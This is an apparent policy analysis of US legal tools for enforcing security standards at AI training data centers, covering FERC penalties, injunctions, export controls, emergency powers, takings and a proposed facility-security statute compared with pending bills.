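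Suppose FERC has approved a grid standard that requires owners of large data centers to disconnect their power and cooling controls from the public internet. No such standard exists yet, but it would fit section 215 of the Federal Power Act. Company A refuses, because its maintenance contractor uses that connection to fix faults from another state. The case could go through these stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Usual time |
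|---|---|---|
| Notice of violation | A regional body working under NERC | A has 30 days to respond |
| Time to correct | The regional body and NERC, which approve A's plan | Often several months |
| Penalty | The regional body and NERC, subject to review by FERC | Takes effect 31 days after NERC files it, unless FERC steps in |
| Injunction | A federal district judge | Days for a temporary order, months for a lasting one |
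| Contempt | The same judge | Days or weeks after A misses the court's deadline |
| Criminal charge | The Justice Department, then a jury | Often more than a year |

Most companies settle at one of the first three stages. In January 2019 NERC filed a settlement in which a utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the grid's cybersecurity standards, 13 of which NERC considered serious. NERC withheld the utility's name for security reasons, but news organizations identified it as Duke Energy. Most of the violations dated from 2015 to 2018, so in some cases more than three years passed between the violation and the fine.

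A company that contests a penalty can delay payment much longer. FERC accused the bank Barclays of manipulating electricity prices between 2006 and 2008 and ordered it to pay a $435 million penalty in July 2013. Barclays refused, FERC sued, and they settled in 2017 for $105 million. The case concerned trading rather than security, but the procedure would be much the same if FERC itself fined company A.

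Under section 314 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can ask a district court to stop a violation and enforce compliance before the penalty case finishes. If A's open connection put the grid in immediate danger, a judge could order A to disconnect it within days. A temporary restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge must hold a fuller hearing to keep A under an order after that.

If A ignored the order, it would be in contempt of court. In February 2023 a judge told Twitter to hand over data from Donald Trump's account by 5 p.m. that day or pay $50,000, with the fine doubling every day. Twitter complied on the third day and owed $350,000. At that rate the total would have passed $50 billion on the 20th day. A judge would be unlikely to let a fine grow that large, but can consider a company's wealth when setting the amount. A judge can also jail an executive who has the power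 to comply and refuses.

These fines have to stop when the company obeys. A fine that punishes past disobedience is a penalty for criminal contempt, and a large one requires a jury trial. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned $52 million in fines against a miners' union because they were criminal and had been imposed without a jury trial.

FERC can send evidence of a crime to the Justice Department but cannot bring charges itself. A person who willfully and knowingly violates the Federal Power Act faces up to five years in prison. For willful violations of export law or IEEPA, the maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, which could be difficult if A had openly challenged the standard in court and followed its lawyers' advice.

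### What the fines add up to

Agencies normally raise their maximum civil fines every year to keep up with inflation. They did not in 2026, because the government shutdown of late 2025 prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price data that the law requires. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts. The current maximums are:

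| Law | Maximum penalty | One violation that lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 316A | $1,584,648 per violation, per day | About $578 million |
| Transportation security directives | $14,602 per violation, up to $584,078 in one action against a large company | At most $584,078 in one action |
| Defense Production Act | $10,000, a year in prison, or both, after conviction for a willful violation | The same, for one offense |
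| Export Control Reform Act | $374,474 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | Depends on the number and value of the transactions |
| IEEPA | $377,700 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | Depends on the number and value of the transactions |

The Federal Power Act figure comes from a FERC notice in the Federal Register. It is the only penalty in the table that could amount to a noticeable share of a 500-megawatt campus's value. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that rate, the campus would cost $25 billion to $30 billion, and a full year of maximum fines under the Act for one violation would equal about 2 percent of that.

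The owner is more likely to compare the fine with the cost of obeying. If disconnecting the controls meant spending $5 million a year on technicians at the campus, A would be foolish to risk $578 million. But a different requirement might mean closing the campus for two months to rebuild its internal network. Spread over five years, the site costs about $15 million a day, so the closure would waste about $900 million. The companies might then prefer to pay the fine for a year and make the change when they next replaced the machines.

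Several violations at once would change that calculation, since three lasting a year each could bring the maximum to $1.7 billion. But FERC and NERC rarely come close to the maximum. The $10 million settlement averaged about $79,000 a violation, regardless of how long each one had lasted. A company that expected similar treatment would make cheap improvements and might put off expensive ones. The fine would also weigh more heavily on A, which owns the land, building and power equipment, than on B, which owns the costly chips.

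TSA's fines would hardly matter to companies this large, even if its directives covered them. Under the federal regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Maximum penalty amounts*, a large company reaches the limit for one action after 40 violations. That limit is about what the example site costs per hour. Airlines face higher maximums of $42,657 per violation and $1.2 million per action. The Department of Homeland Security's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2025) explains that this is because Congress raised the limits for aviation security in 2024. Pipelines and railroads did not get the same increase.

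The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine has not changed since 1950, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. The annual inflation adjustment applies only to civil penalties, and this one is criminal. A general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, can raise a company's fine to $200,000, or to twice what the company gained or someone else lost through the crime. The House bill to renew the act, published by the U.S. Congress, would raise the act's own fine to $100,000. None of these fixed sums would worry company B, but its executives would probably take the possibility of a year in prison seriously.

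Export fines can grow much larger because they rise with the number and value of the transactions. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. If Commerce controlled C's weights and C let 40 foreign engineers open them without a license, 40 violations at the basic maximum would come to about $15 million. Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce, and DOE* lists an alternative maximum of twice the transaction's value. That could be far higher for a model that cost billions to train, but it is unclear what value a court would put on letting an engineer open the weights.

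### Whether a company can demand a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", which are broadly the kinds of case that English courts of law tried with juries. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own in-house judges. The Court reasoned that the penalties are meant to punish, which is a role for courts of law, and that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud claims juries have long decided. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision could cast doubt on penalties under more than 200 statutes.

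In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided June 4, 2026, the Court limited the effect of that ruling. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data, including $57 million for AT&T and about $80 million for T-Mobile. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the process began with news reports in 2018 and that the FCC did not issue its orders until 2024. AT&T paid under protest and argued that it had a right to a jury first.

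The companies lost, 8–1. The FCC's procedure works as follows:

1. The FCC notifies the company of the alleged violation and gives it a chance to respond.
2. It issues an order that sets the penalty.
3. The company can pay and appeal to a court without a jury, or it can refuse to pay.
4. If it refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue. A jury can then decide the case afresh, without deferring to the FCC.

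Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FCC's order does not bind the company until the government wins that lawsuit. The FCC cannot seize the money, the unpaid fine accrues no interest, and the commission cannot hold it against the company in other proceedings. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) says the Court views the orders as statements of what the FCC thinks. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties by taking money from a person's wages or tax refund.

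The AT&T ruling helps FERC. The Congressional Research Service cites the Federal Power Act's rules for hydropower as an example of a similar procedure, because FERC has to sue a company that does not pay a penalty within 60 days, and the court reviews the facts and law afresh. Section 316A applies the same rules to FERC's penalties in the electricity business. Companies are challenging the hydropower procedure, and a court had paused their case to wait for the AT&T ruling.

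A penalty from NERC is less certain to survive a challenge, because after FERC reviews it the company goes to an appeals court, which has no jury. The government would rely on *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), in which the Supreme Court allowed workplace safety fines without a jury because Congress had created new duties unknown to the common law. A rule about remote access to cooling controls looks more like a workplace safety rule than like fraud. A company would reply that the rule is a detailed version of the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, and that juries routinely decide negligence cases. The government has the better argument if the standard is precise and technical, but its argument is weaker if the rule only requires "reasonable" security.

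TSA also decides penalty cases inside the agency, so it would need the same argument. Commerce has a stronger case for its export fines, because the Supreme Court has long let Congress leave decisions about foreign commerce to agencies.

The main effect would be to give a company like A a stronger reason not to pay. It would owe no interest while it waited, and the Justice Department might decide that the case was not worth its time. Neither *Jarkesy* nor *AT&T* makes injunctions harder to get, since judges have always granted them without a jury. An agency that cares more about securing the facility than collecting a penalty should therefore seek an injunction first.

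### Withholding licenses, contracts and chips

The government can also pressure a company by withholding something the company wants. The government then does not have to prove a violation, and there is no fine for a jury to review.

Contracts give the government less leverage than their political importance suggests. When the administration turned against Anthropic in February 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, removed the company from its AI website and its list of approved suppliers. Besides the Pentagon agreement, Harris and Cho could find only one federal contract with Anthropic, a State Department award of $18,960. Some defense contractors stopped using Claude and others waited. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the announcement. A dispute with the government can bring in customers as well as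 drive them away when a developer has a large public business.

Licenses matter more to a company with operations abroad. Company B, for example, needs them to send advanced chips to many foreign data centers. If officials left its applications unanswered, B could lose business to a competitor within months. Commerce can also punish a violation of export law with a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports. In April 2018 it used one to cut off the Chinese equipment maker ZTE from American suppliers, and ZTE announced within a month that its main operations had stopped. In June, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accept outside compliance monitors. Failing to build a fence is not an export violation, so Commerce could not lawfully issue a denial order against A for that.

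Withholding chips inside the United States would be harder still. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could try to do so under the Defense Production Act by allocating scarce chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or by ordering other companies to put different work ahead of training advanced models. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and considers it unlikely.

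Critics object that this pressure lets officials obtain what Congress has not authorized and avoid the courts. A company that needs a license within days can't wait a year for a ruling, so it agrees to the terms and nobody sues. Export controls are even harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company therefore can't use the usual argument that a decision was arbitrary, and must show that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly went beyond its statute. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 and lifted the controls before any court ruled on them.

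Defenders of the practice reply that nobody has a right to a government contract or an export license, and that officials should not have to keep dealing with a company whose security worries them. They can add that a company can still challenge officials in court. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it sued over its supply-chain designation. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce a group's business partners in order to punish its speech.

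The reply is convincing for contracts, where a supplier can usually survive the wait and the government needs room to choose. It is much weaker for export restrictions that take effect within hours. Anthropic's success in California also depended partly on its public criticism of the government, which the First Amendment protects. If A refused to build a fence because of the cost, it would have no speech to defend, and Commerce could delay its partners' licenses without giving a reason. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring agencies to give written reasons and decide quickly whenever they withhold a license on security grounds.

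### Shutting the site down

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act sometimes appears in discussions of an emergency "off switch" for AI. After the President proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency, he may close certain stations and devices or let a federal department use them. The law covers two things that might be at the example site:

- **Radio stations.** A microwave link on the roof would count. The President could close it, but the campus would still have its fiber cables.
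- **Devices that emit electromagnetic radiation.** The law covers frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz, and AI chips run at one or two gigahertz, so they give off some radiation in that range. But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added those words in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers could steer by American transmitters. A server in a metal rack is no use to a pilot.

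The President may also change the FCC's rules for a wider group of devices, and the five-mile condition does not apply to that power. Those rules mainly prevent interference with radio signals, so changing them would not require C to encrypt its weights. Section 606(c) therefore fails the coverage test at the example site.

The next paragraph of the law, section 606(d), fits a little better. It lets the President close or take control of facilities for "wire communication", which the act defines to include equipment and services connected with sending signals by cable. The government might argue that B's network rooms qualify, but it would have more trouble arguing this for the thousands of machines that train a model and send nothing to anyone outside. Section 606(d) also requires a proclamation of war or threat of war, so a general emergency over the theft of AI models would not be enough.

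Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Secretary of Energy to order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power during a war or an electricity emergency. In May 2025 the Energy Department used this authority to keep a Michigan coal plant open just before it was due to close, and has renewed the order repeatedly. In January 2026, during a severe winter storm, the department authorized grid operators to call on backup generators at data centers.

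At the example site, the Secretary could probably use section 202(c) to order that A's generators support the grid, or that homes get power before the campus when there is too little for both. Either order could slow or stop training. But the order would have to address a shortage of electricity, so the Secretary could not cut off the campus just because C had left its weights unprotected.

A declared grid security emergency would give the Secretary something closer to a real shutdown power. Suppose hackers took over B's job scheduler and began swinging the site's power demand up and down by 100 megawatts. Under section 215A, the Secretary could order B to hold its demand steady or disconnect, if B counted as a user of the critical equipment that the law protects. Once the grid was safe, the Secretary would have no further authority, even if the hackers still had access to C's models.

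An injunction might work better than any of these emergency powers. If A violated a valid grid standard and ignored narrower orders, a judge could forbid it to draw power from the transmission network until it complied. Courts are reluctant to close a business when a narrower order would be enough, so the judge would probably begin with an order limited to the control system that caused the violation.

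### Taking the site over

Under *Youngstown*, the President cannot seize the campus on his own authority, and the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapsed long ago. But section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (50 U.S.C. 3816), a seizure law that Truman chose not to use, is still in force. It allows the President to order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy. If a company refuses to fill the order, he may take over its plant and run it to produce them.

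That law has no use at the basic example site, which supplies nothing to the military. In the Pentagon contract variant, the government could argue that a model built only for soldiers is an "article". C would answer that Congress in 1948 meant physical goods such as shells and steel. Even if the government won, it could seize and run the campus to produce the military model, but not to punish poor security elsewhere.

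The government could also buy the campus against its owner's will. When an agency has authority to acquire land for a public purpose, it can file a declaration in court, deposit the estimated value and take ownership at once, and the judge can set the final price later. But the agency must have money from Congress, and few agencies have $25 billion available. If the government took only A's land and building, which would cost much less, B and C could seek compensation for the leases they lost.

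### When the government must pay

A takeover, even a temporary one, almost always counts as a taking under the Fifth Amendment, so the government has to pay for it. During the Second World War, the Army ran a private laundry in Omaha for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner was entitled to the rental value of the plant and to payment for the customers it had lost. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had to cover some of the operating losses at a mine it had seized to prevent a strike. If federal officials ran the example site for six months, the government could owe all three companies a great deal.

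A shutdown usually costs the government less. In 1942 it ordered most gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the owners were not entitled to compensation, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. C could argue that its case is different because the country was then in a total war and because a training cluster loses value much faster than gold in the ground. A short closure to fix a dangerous fault would probably not be a taking, but one that lasted for most of the chips' useful life might be.

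To decide whether an ordinary security rule is a taking that requires compensation, courts would apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They would consider the economic harm to the owner, how far the rule upsets reasonable expectations about the investment, and the character of the government's action. An owner required to spend $50 million on barriers for a $7 billion building would lose less than 1 percent of the building's value and would almost certainly receive no compensation.

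Under Section 606, the President determines fair compensation when the government uses or controls a station. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The section does not expressly provide compensation for closing a station.

### How the owner can challenge an order

The company has to find the right court, because Congress has written different rules for different statutes:

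| What the company challenges | Where it files | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A FERC order | First with FERC for a rehearing, then in a federal court of appeals | 30 days for the rehearing request, then 60 days for the court |
| A TSA security directive | A federal court of appeals | 60 days |
| A supply-chain order under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The D.C. Circuit | 60 days |
| An order under the Defense Production Act or IEEPA | Usually a federal district court | Generally six years |
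| An export control order | A federal district court, on narrow grounds | Generally six years |
| A refusal to pay for a taking | The Court of Federal Claims, if the claim is above $10,000 | Six years |

A company can easily miss the short deadlines if an order looks unimportant at first. One that lets the 60 days pass may still have a defense when the agency later sues. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a district court in an enforcement case must normally decide for itself whether the agency read the law correctly, unless Congress has clearly barred it from doing so. The ruling concerned a different review statute, so A would be unwise to depend on it.

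Where the Administrative Procedure Act applies, an owner could challenge a final order in court without waiting for fines to build up. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), an Idaho couple had received an order to restore land that EPA said was a protected wetland, and they faced fines of up to $75,000 a day if they disobeyed. EPA argued that they could not challenge the order until the agency sued to enforce it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act allowed them to sue at once.

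Suing does not suspend the order, so the company must ask the agency or the court for a stay. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, and how a stay would affect other people and the public interest. A would have difficulty getting a stay of an order to install a gate, since it could recover or absorb the cost. C would have a better case against an order to reveal its training methods, because winning later would not make them secret again. National security is part of the public interest, which is one reason courts may refuse a stay even when the legal question is close. The California and D.C. courts reached opposite results on interim relief for Anthropic within two weeks of each other.

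The government may say that its reasons are classified. A judge can usually read classified material in private without showing it to the company, and IEEPA expressly allows this, but courts prefer not to rely on it. Neither the Supreme Court in the TikTok case nor the Seventh Circuit in *Grand Trunk* relied on the government's classified evidence.

A company still has some right to know why the government is acting against it. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before it lost its property. It had no right to the classified evidence. If an agency told C only that a foreign service had targeted its campus, C could demand the unclassified basis for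 that claim, but it might have to argue against any classified evidence without seeing it.

The government has less room to keep secrets if it brings a criminal charge. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let the government substitute an unclassified summary for a secret document if the summary gives the defendant substantially the same ability to prepare a defense. If no summary is good enough and the government will not release the document, the judge can dismiss the charge. An agency would therefore do better to seek an injunction than a conviction if its case against A relied on an intelligence source it could not reveal.

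## Drafting a new statute where existing law falls short

Congress could fill most of these gaps with one statute that explicitly covers training facilities. Congress's power over private data centers is untested in court but probably broad enough for a security standard. Deciding what the statute should contain is harder, but a federal program for chemical plants that ran from 2007 to 2023 is a useful model for most of those choices.

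### Congress's power over private data centers

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court said this power covers three categories: the channels of interstate commerce, its instrumentalities (such as trucks and telephone lines), and activities that substantially affect it. A September 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress could directly regulate how companies design, build and operate data centers. According to a summary by Legis1, lower courts have widely treated the internet as both a channel and an instrumentality, and data centers perform vital functions in it.

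No court has decided whether the commerce power covers data centers themselves. Davidson (2026), in *Some lawmakers wants to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*, reports that analysts expect complicated legal battles if Congress gets this wrong. A campus used only for training is also less obviously part of the internet than one that serves websites. But the third part of the commerce power should still cover the example site, because company B rents out computing power and developer C sells its models across the country. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court let Congress regulate strip mining on private land.

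Congress could also use the tax code. A company can currently deduct the full cost of new chips in the year it installs them. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) proposes to deny this benefit to AI data centers that lack a high environmental rating, and Congress could similarly make it conditional on a security certificate. If B bought $10 billion of chips, the immediate deduction would cut that year's tax by $2.1 billion. Having to spread the deduction over the usual six tax years would cost B about $260 million, assuming a discount rate of 8 percent a year. B could still accept that loss and leave the site's security unchanged.

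Conditions on federal grants would not affect a company that takes no federal money. Congress also cannot order state officials to inspect the campus, so it would need federal inspectors or states that volunteer.

Free speech is a smaller obstacle to a security standard than to some other AI laws, because a rule about how C stores its weights would not stop anyone from publishing. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a law classifying AI research would face a very demanding test.

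### How the chemical program worked

In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power over high-risk chemical plants, in a single section of a spending law. The department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards the next year, and Congress passed a fuller statute in 2014. The program had six main parts:

1. **Reporting.** The department listed about 300 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. A facility that held that much had 60 days to file an online questionnaire.
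2. **Risk tiers.** The department estimated what an attacker could do with the chemicals. It released most facilities from further duties and put the rest in four tiers.
3. **Performance standards.** Eighteen standards covered subjects such as fences, theft, computer security and background checks. Facilities in the top tier had to meet them more fully.
4. **Site plans.** Each facility assessed its weaknesses and wrote a plan. The department could not reject a plan merely because it lacked a particular measure, such as a certain kind of fence, if it met the standards.
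5. **Inspections.** Inspectors visited before the department approved a plan and returned later to see whether the facility was following it.
6. **Enforcement.** A facility that broke the rules received a written notice and an order to comply within 180 days at most. If it did not, the department could fine it up to $25,000 a day (before inflation adjustments), order it to cease operations, or both. Where lives were in imminent danger, the department could order a shutdown without a hearing.

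### What the program achieved

The program started badly. By the end of 2011 the department had not approved any site plans. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that reviewing the roughly 3,100 plans in the queue could take another seven to nine years. That April, an explosion at a fertilizer business in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The business held far more ammonium nitrate than the threshold but had never filed the questionnaire, so the department did not know about it.

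The department cleared the backlog after Congress and GAO pressed it to simplify its reviews. But in 2015 GAO found that nearly half of the inspected facilities it examined were not fully following their approved plans, and in 2020 it found that the program's cybersecurity guidance was more than ten years old. Environmental groups complained that the department could not make a plant remove the target by switching to a safer chemical.

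The chemical industry came to support the program. Companies liked being able to choose their own measures, and many had already paid for them. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program lapsed at the end of that month. It covered about 3,200 facilities. CISA, which ran it by then, could no longer inspect them, fine them or check their employees' names against the terrorist watchlist. CISA had said that it found at least one security gap in more than a third of its inspections.

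That figure is better evidence than the absence of a terrorist attack on a covered plant, because such attacks were very rare before the program too. It suggests inspections found weaknesses owners had missed or ignored, although it comes from the agency that wanted the program back.

### Who is covered, and by which agency

The chemical law placed its duties on a facility's owner or operator. A training facility may have a tenant that controls the most valuable thing on the site, so an AI version has to name all three companies:

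> The owner of a covered site, the operator of its computers, and any developer that trains or stores a covered model there shall file one security plan. Each is responsible for the parts of the site that it controls.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a lapsed bill from Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, lacked such a clause. It would have made developers follow CISA standards for protecting model weights, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The owner of a large AI data center would only have had to report the facility's location and the owner's name. At the example site, C would have had to protect its model weights, but the bill would not have required A to secure the site's perimeter.

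The threshold could combine electricity use and training computation, as the section on writing a standard explains. Congress then has to decide who may change it. Representative Jay Obernolte's July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Department of Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. That restriction reassures small companies, but it would be a mistake in a security law. Developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computation, and the agency could not extend the law to those models. The West explosion is a reason to let the agency compare companies' reports with utility records to find sites that never report.

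A new statute could assign facilities to security tiers based on what a thief or saboteur would gain. The top tier would cover facilities that hold unreleased models with dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, and the lowest would cover those that hold only models whose weights anyone can download. A facility would move up when it received a more capable model.

Four agencies are plausible choices to run the program:

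| Agency | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | It has run a similar inspection program | It has lost many staff |
| Commerce | It already deals with AI developers | It also promotes the industry |
| Energy | It protects nuclear weapons secrets | It wants developers as tenants on its land |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | It knows most about foreign hackers | An intelligence agency would be inspecting American businesses |

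CISA, with the NSA advising on threats, is probably the best choice if Congress pays for enough inspectors. The 2024 bill divided the work of writing standards similarly. Making one agency responsible for the building and another for the computers would recreate the gaps that the single plan is meant to close.

### Plans, inspections and orders

The chemical law's rule on site plans would need a small change, because some AI security requirements are measurable:

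> The agency may not reject a plan for lacking a particular measure if the plan meets every numerical limit in the standards. A company shall follow its plan from the day of filing.

The second sentence would prevent a backlog from leaving sites without a binding plan. A backlog is also less likely here, since there are far fewer frontier training facilities than chemical plants. The standards could address the environmental groups' complaint by requiring C to delete unneeded copies of its weights, which would leave fewer targets to guard.

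The statute should authorize inspectors to enter facilities, require the agency to seek a warrant if a company refuses, and allow approved contractors to take part in inspections. The 2014 chemical law expressly allowed inspectors from outside the government. The chemical program's 2007 rules had created a secrecy category for facilities' security information, and an AI law would need one as well.

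Another law could easily undermine that secrecy. For example, Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would, according to King & Spalding, require data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more to report their backup power, stored fuel and distance from the property line, among other things. The government would then have to publish much of this information. Communities have good reasons to want it, but it could also help someone plan an attack on a generator. Congress could let the security agency withhold the most sensitive details.

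The chemical program's fines and deadlines would not suit the example site. A fine of $25,000 a day is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $15 million a day that the campus costs, while the $1 million in the 2024 bill would be about 7 percent. A compliance period of 180 days makes sense for a new fence, but a thief could copy C's weights in a few days. An order could therefore start with something narrower than a shutdown:

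> If a violation puts a covered model at immediate risk of theft, the agency may order the operator to disconnect the affected systems from outside networks for up to 10 days. A longer order, or an order to stop work at the whole site, requires court approval.

C could keep training during those 10 days if its data was already inside. Congress should also require the agency to sue in district court to collect fines, which would avoid most disputes about jury trials.

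### State rules and an expiry date

States could set stricter rules than the chemical program's unless those rules actually conflicted with it. The main House proposal on AI, the Great American AI Act, would instead preempt (displace) state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks the preemption clause makes it harmful on balance as written. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* is more favorable and stresses that states would largely keep their authority over how companies deploy AI.

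Timing matters as much as scope. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a proposal by OpenAI, warns that Congress could switch off state laws years before the federal system works. California's law on frontier AI is already in force. A facility statute could avoid the problem by delaying preemption until the federal standards apply, and by limiting its subject:

> Once the federal standards take effect, no state may enforce a different rule on protecting model weights at a covered site. This Act does not affect state building, fire, zoning or environmental law.

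The second sentence matters because states are also passing laws on data centers' electricity and land use. WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026) describes lawsuits over those laws as certain, and a broadly worded federal clause would give companies another argument against the laws. Congress could instead let states set stricter security standards, as it did for chemicals. That would protect people if the federal standard proved weak, but a developer with sites in five states might have to follow five different sets of rules for protecting the same file.

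An expiry date makes Congress review a law about fast-changing technology. It also lets one senator end the program by preventing a vote, as happened in 2023. A compromise is to let only part of the law expire:

> The agency's power to issue new standards ends after seven years, but its power to inspect sites and enforce standards already in effect continues until Congress repeals it.

### The proposals before Congress

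Most current proposals cover AI model testing, and none contains a full security standard for facilities. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Warner, would give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before its release. Missing the deadline would cost at least $100,000 a day after a seven-day chance to comply. A new board would only recommend security practices, including ways to judge the risk from employees. AIP's bill tracker page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), listed no cosponsors for the bill in August.

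The House discussion draft would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire auditors that CAISI licenses. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, listed by Congress Docket as S. 2938, would instead put a testing program in the Energy Department.

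A proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand focuses on security, but only at large Pentagon suppliers. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that these companies would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights, and recertify this information every 90 days. They would also have to report any acute national security risk within 72 hours.

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

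In the table, a dash means that published summaries describe no such clause.

| Proposal and status | Agency | Who is covered | Duties about models | Duties about security | State law and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061 (introduced July 2026) | NSA and NIST | Providers of models that pose serious national risks | NSA access before release; public registration | Recommended practices only | — |
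| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | CAISI | Mainly large frontier developers | Risk plans, incident reports, audits | Only through the developer's plan | Three-year block on state laws about model development |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 (introduced September 2025) | Energy | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Testing before deployment | No facility standard | Ends after seven years unless renewed |
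| Banks-Gillibrand bill, S. 5601 (in committee since September 2026) | Pentagon | Suppliers with contracts of $100 million or more that also meet a research-spending test | — | Reports on protections and incidents, with no minimum | — |
| OpenAI blueprint (company proposal, June 2026) | CAISI | Frontier developers | Evaluation before release, audits | Protection of unreleased weights, in one sentence | Replaces state laws on the same risks |

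The FRONTIER Act, which overlaps with much of the House draft, comes closest to a binding rule on weights. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to publish and follow a plan that includes cybersecurity for unpublished weights. Commerce would set minimum requirements for the plan, and an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Commerce could probably use those minimums to impose real security requirements on C, but A and B would have no duties because the Act applies to developers.

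Other bills would have the NSA give advice. One from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the agency find vulnerabilities in advanced AI and issue guidance on preventing theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. A House bill calls for a similar NSA "AI Security Playbook".

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before then.

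### Why testing a model does not secure a building

A test before release shows what a model can do, but it comes too late to prevent theft during training, when checkpoints of the unfinished model may be stored on C's servers for months. Warner's access rule also applies only if C introduces the model into commerce, so it might never cover a model that C kept for its own research.

Testing can create a new security problem. Warner's bill would have C make its weights available to the NSA, and that could put another copy where a spy might reach it. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the NSA to test the model on C's own protected machines.

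A facility standard has the opposite gap, since a campus could have excellent guards and encryption while C released a model that helps people break into hospitals. Congress may want both laws, because neither can substitute for the other.

### The case for and against a mandate

Opponents of a mandate can argue that its cost would fall hardest on companies trying to catch up with the leaders. A $200 million security program would add less than 1 percent to the price of a $30 billion campus, but 20 percent to that of a $1 billion one. Supporters reply that companies left to themselves will spend too little on security, because outsiders bear much of the harm from a theft, and that a common rule would bind rivals equally. Tiered requirements and a high threshold would reduce the burden on smaller sites, though not for a small company that trains a very dangerous model.

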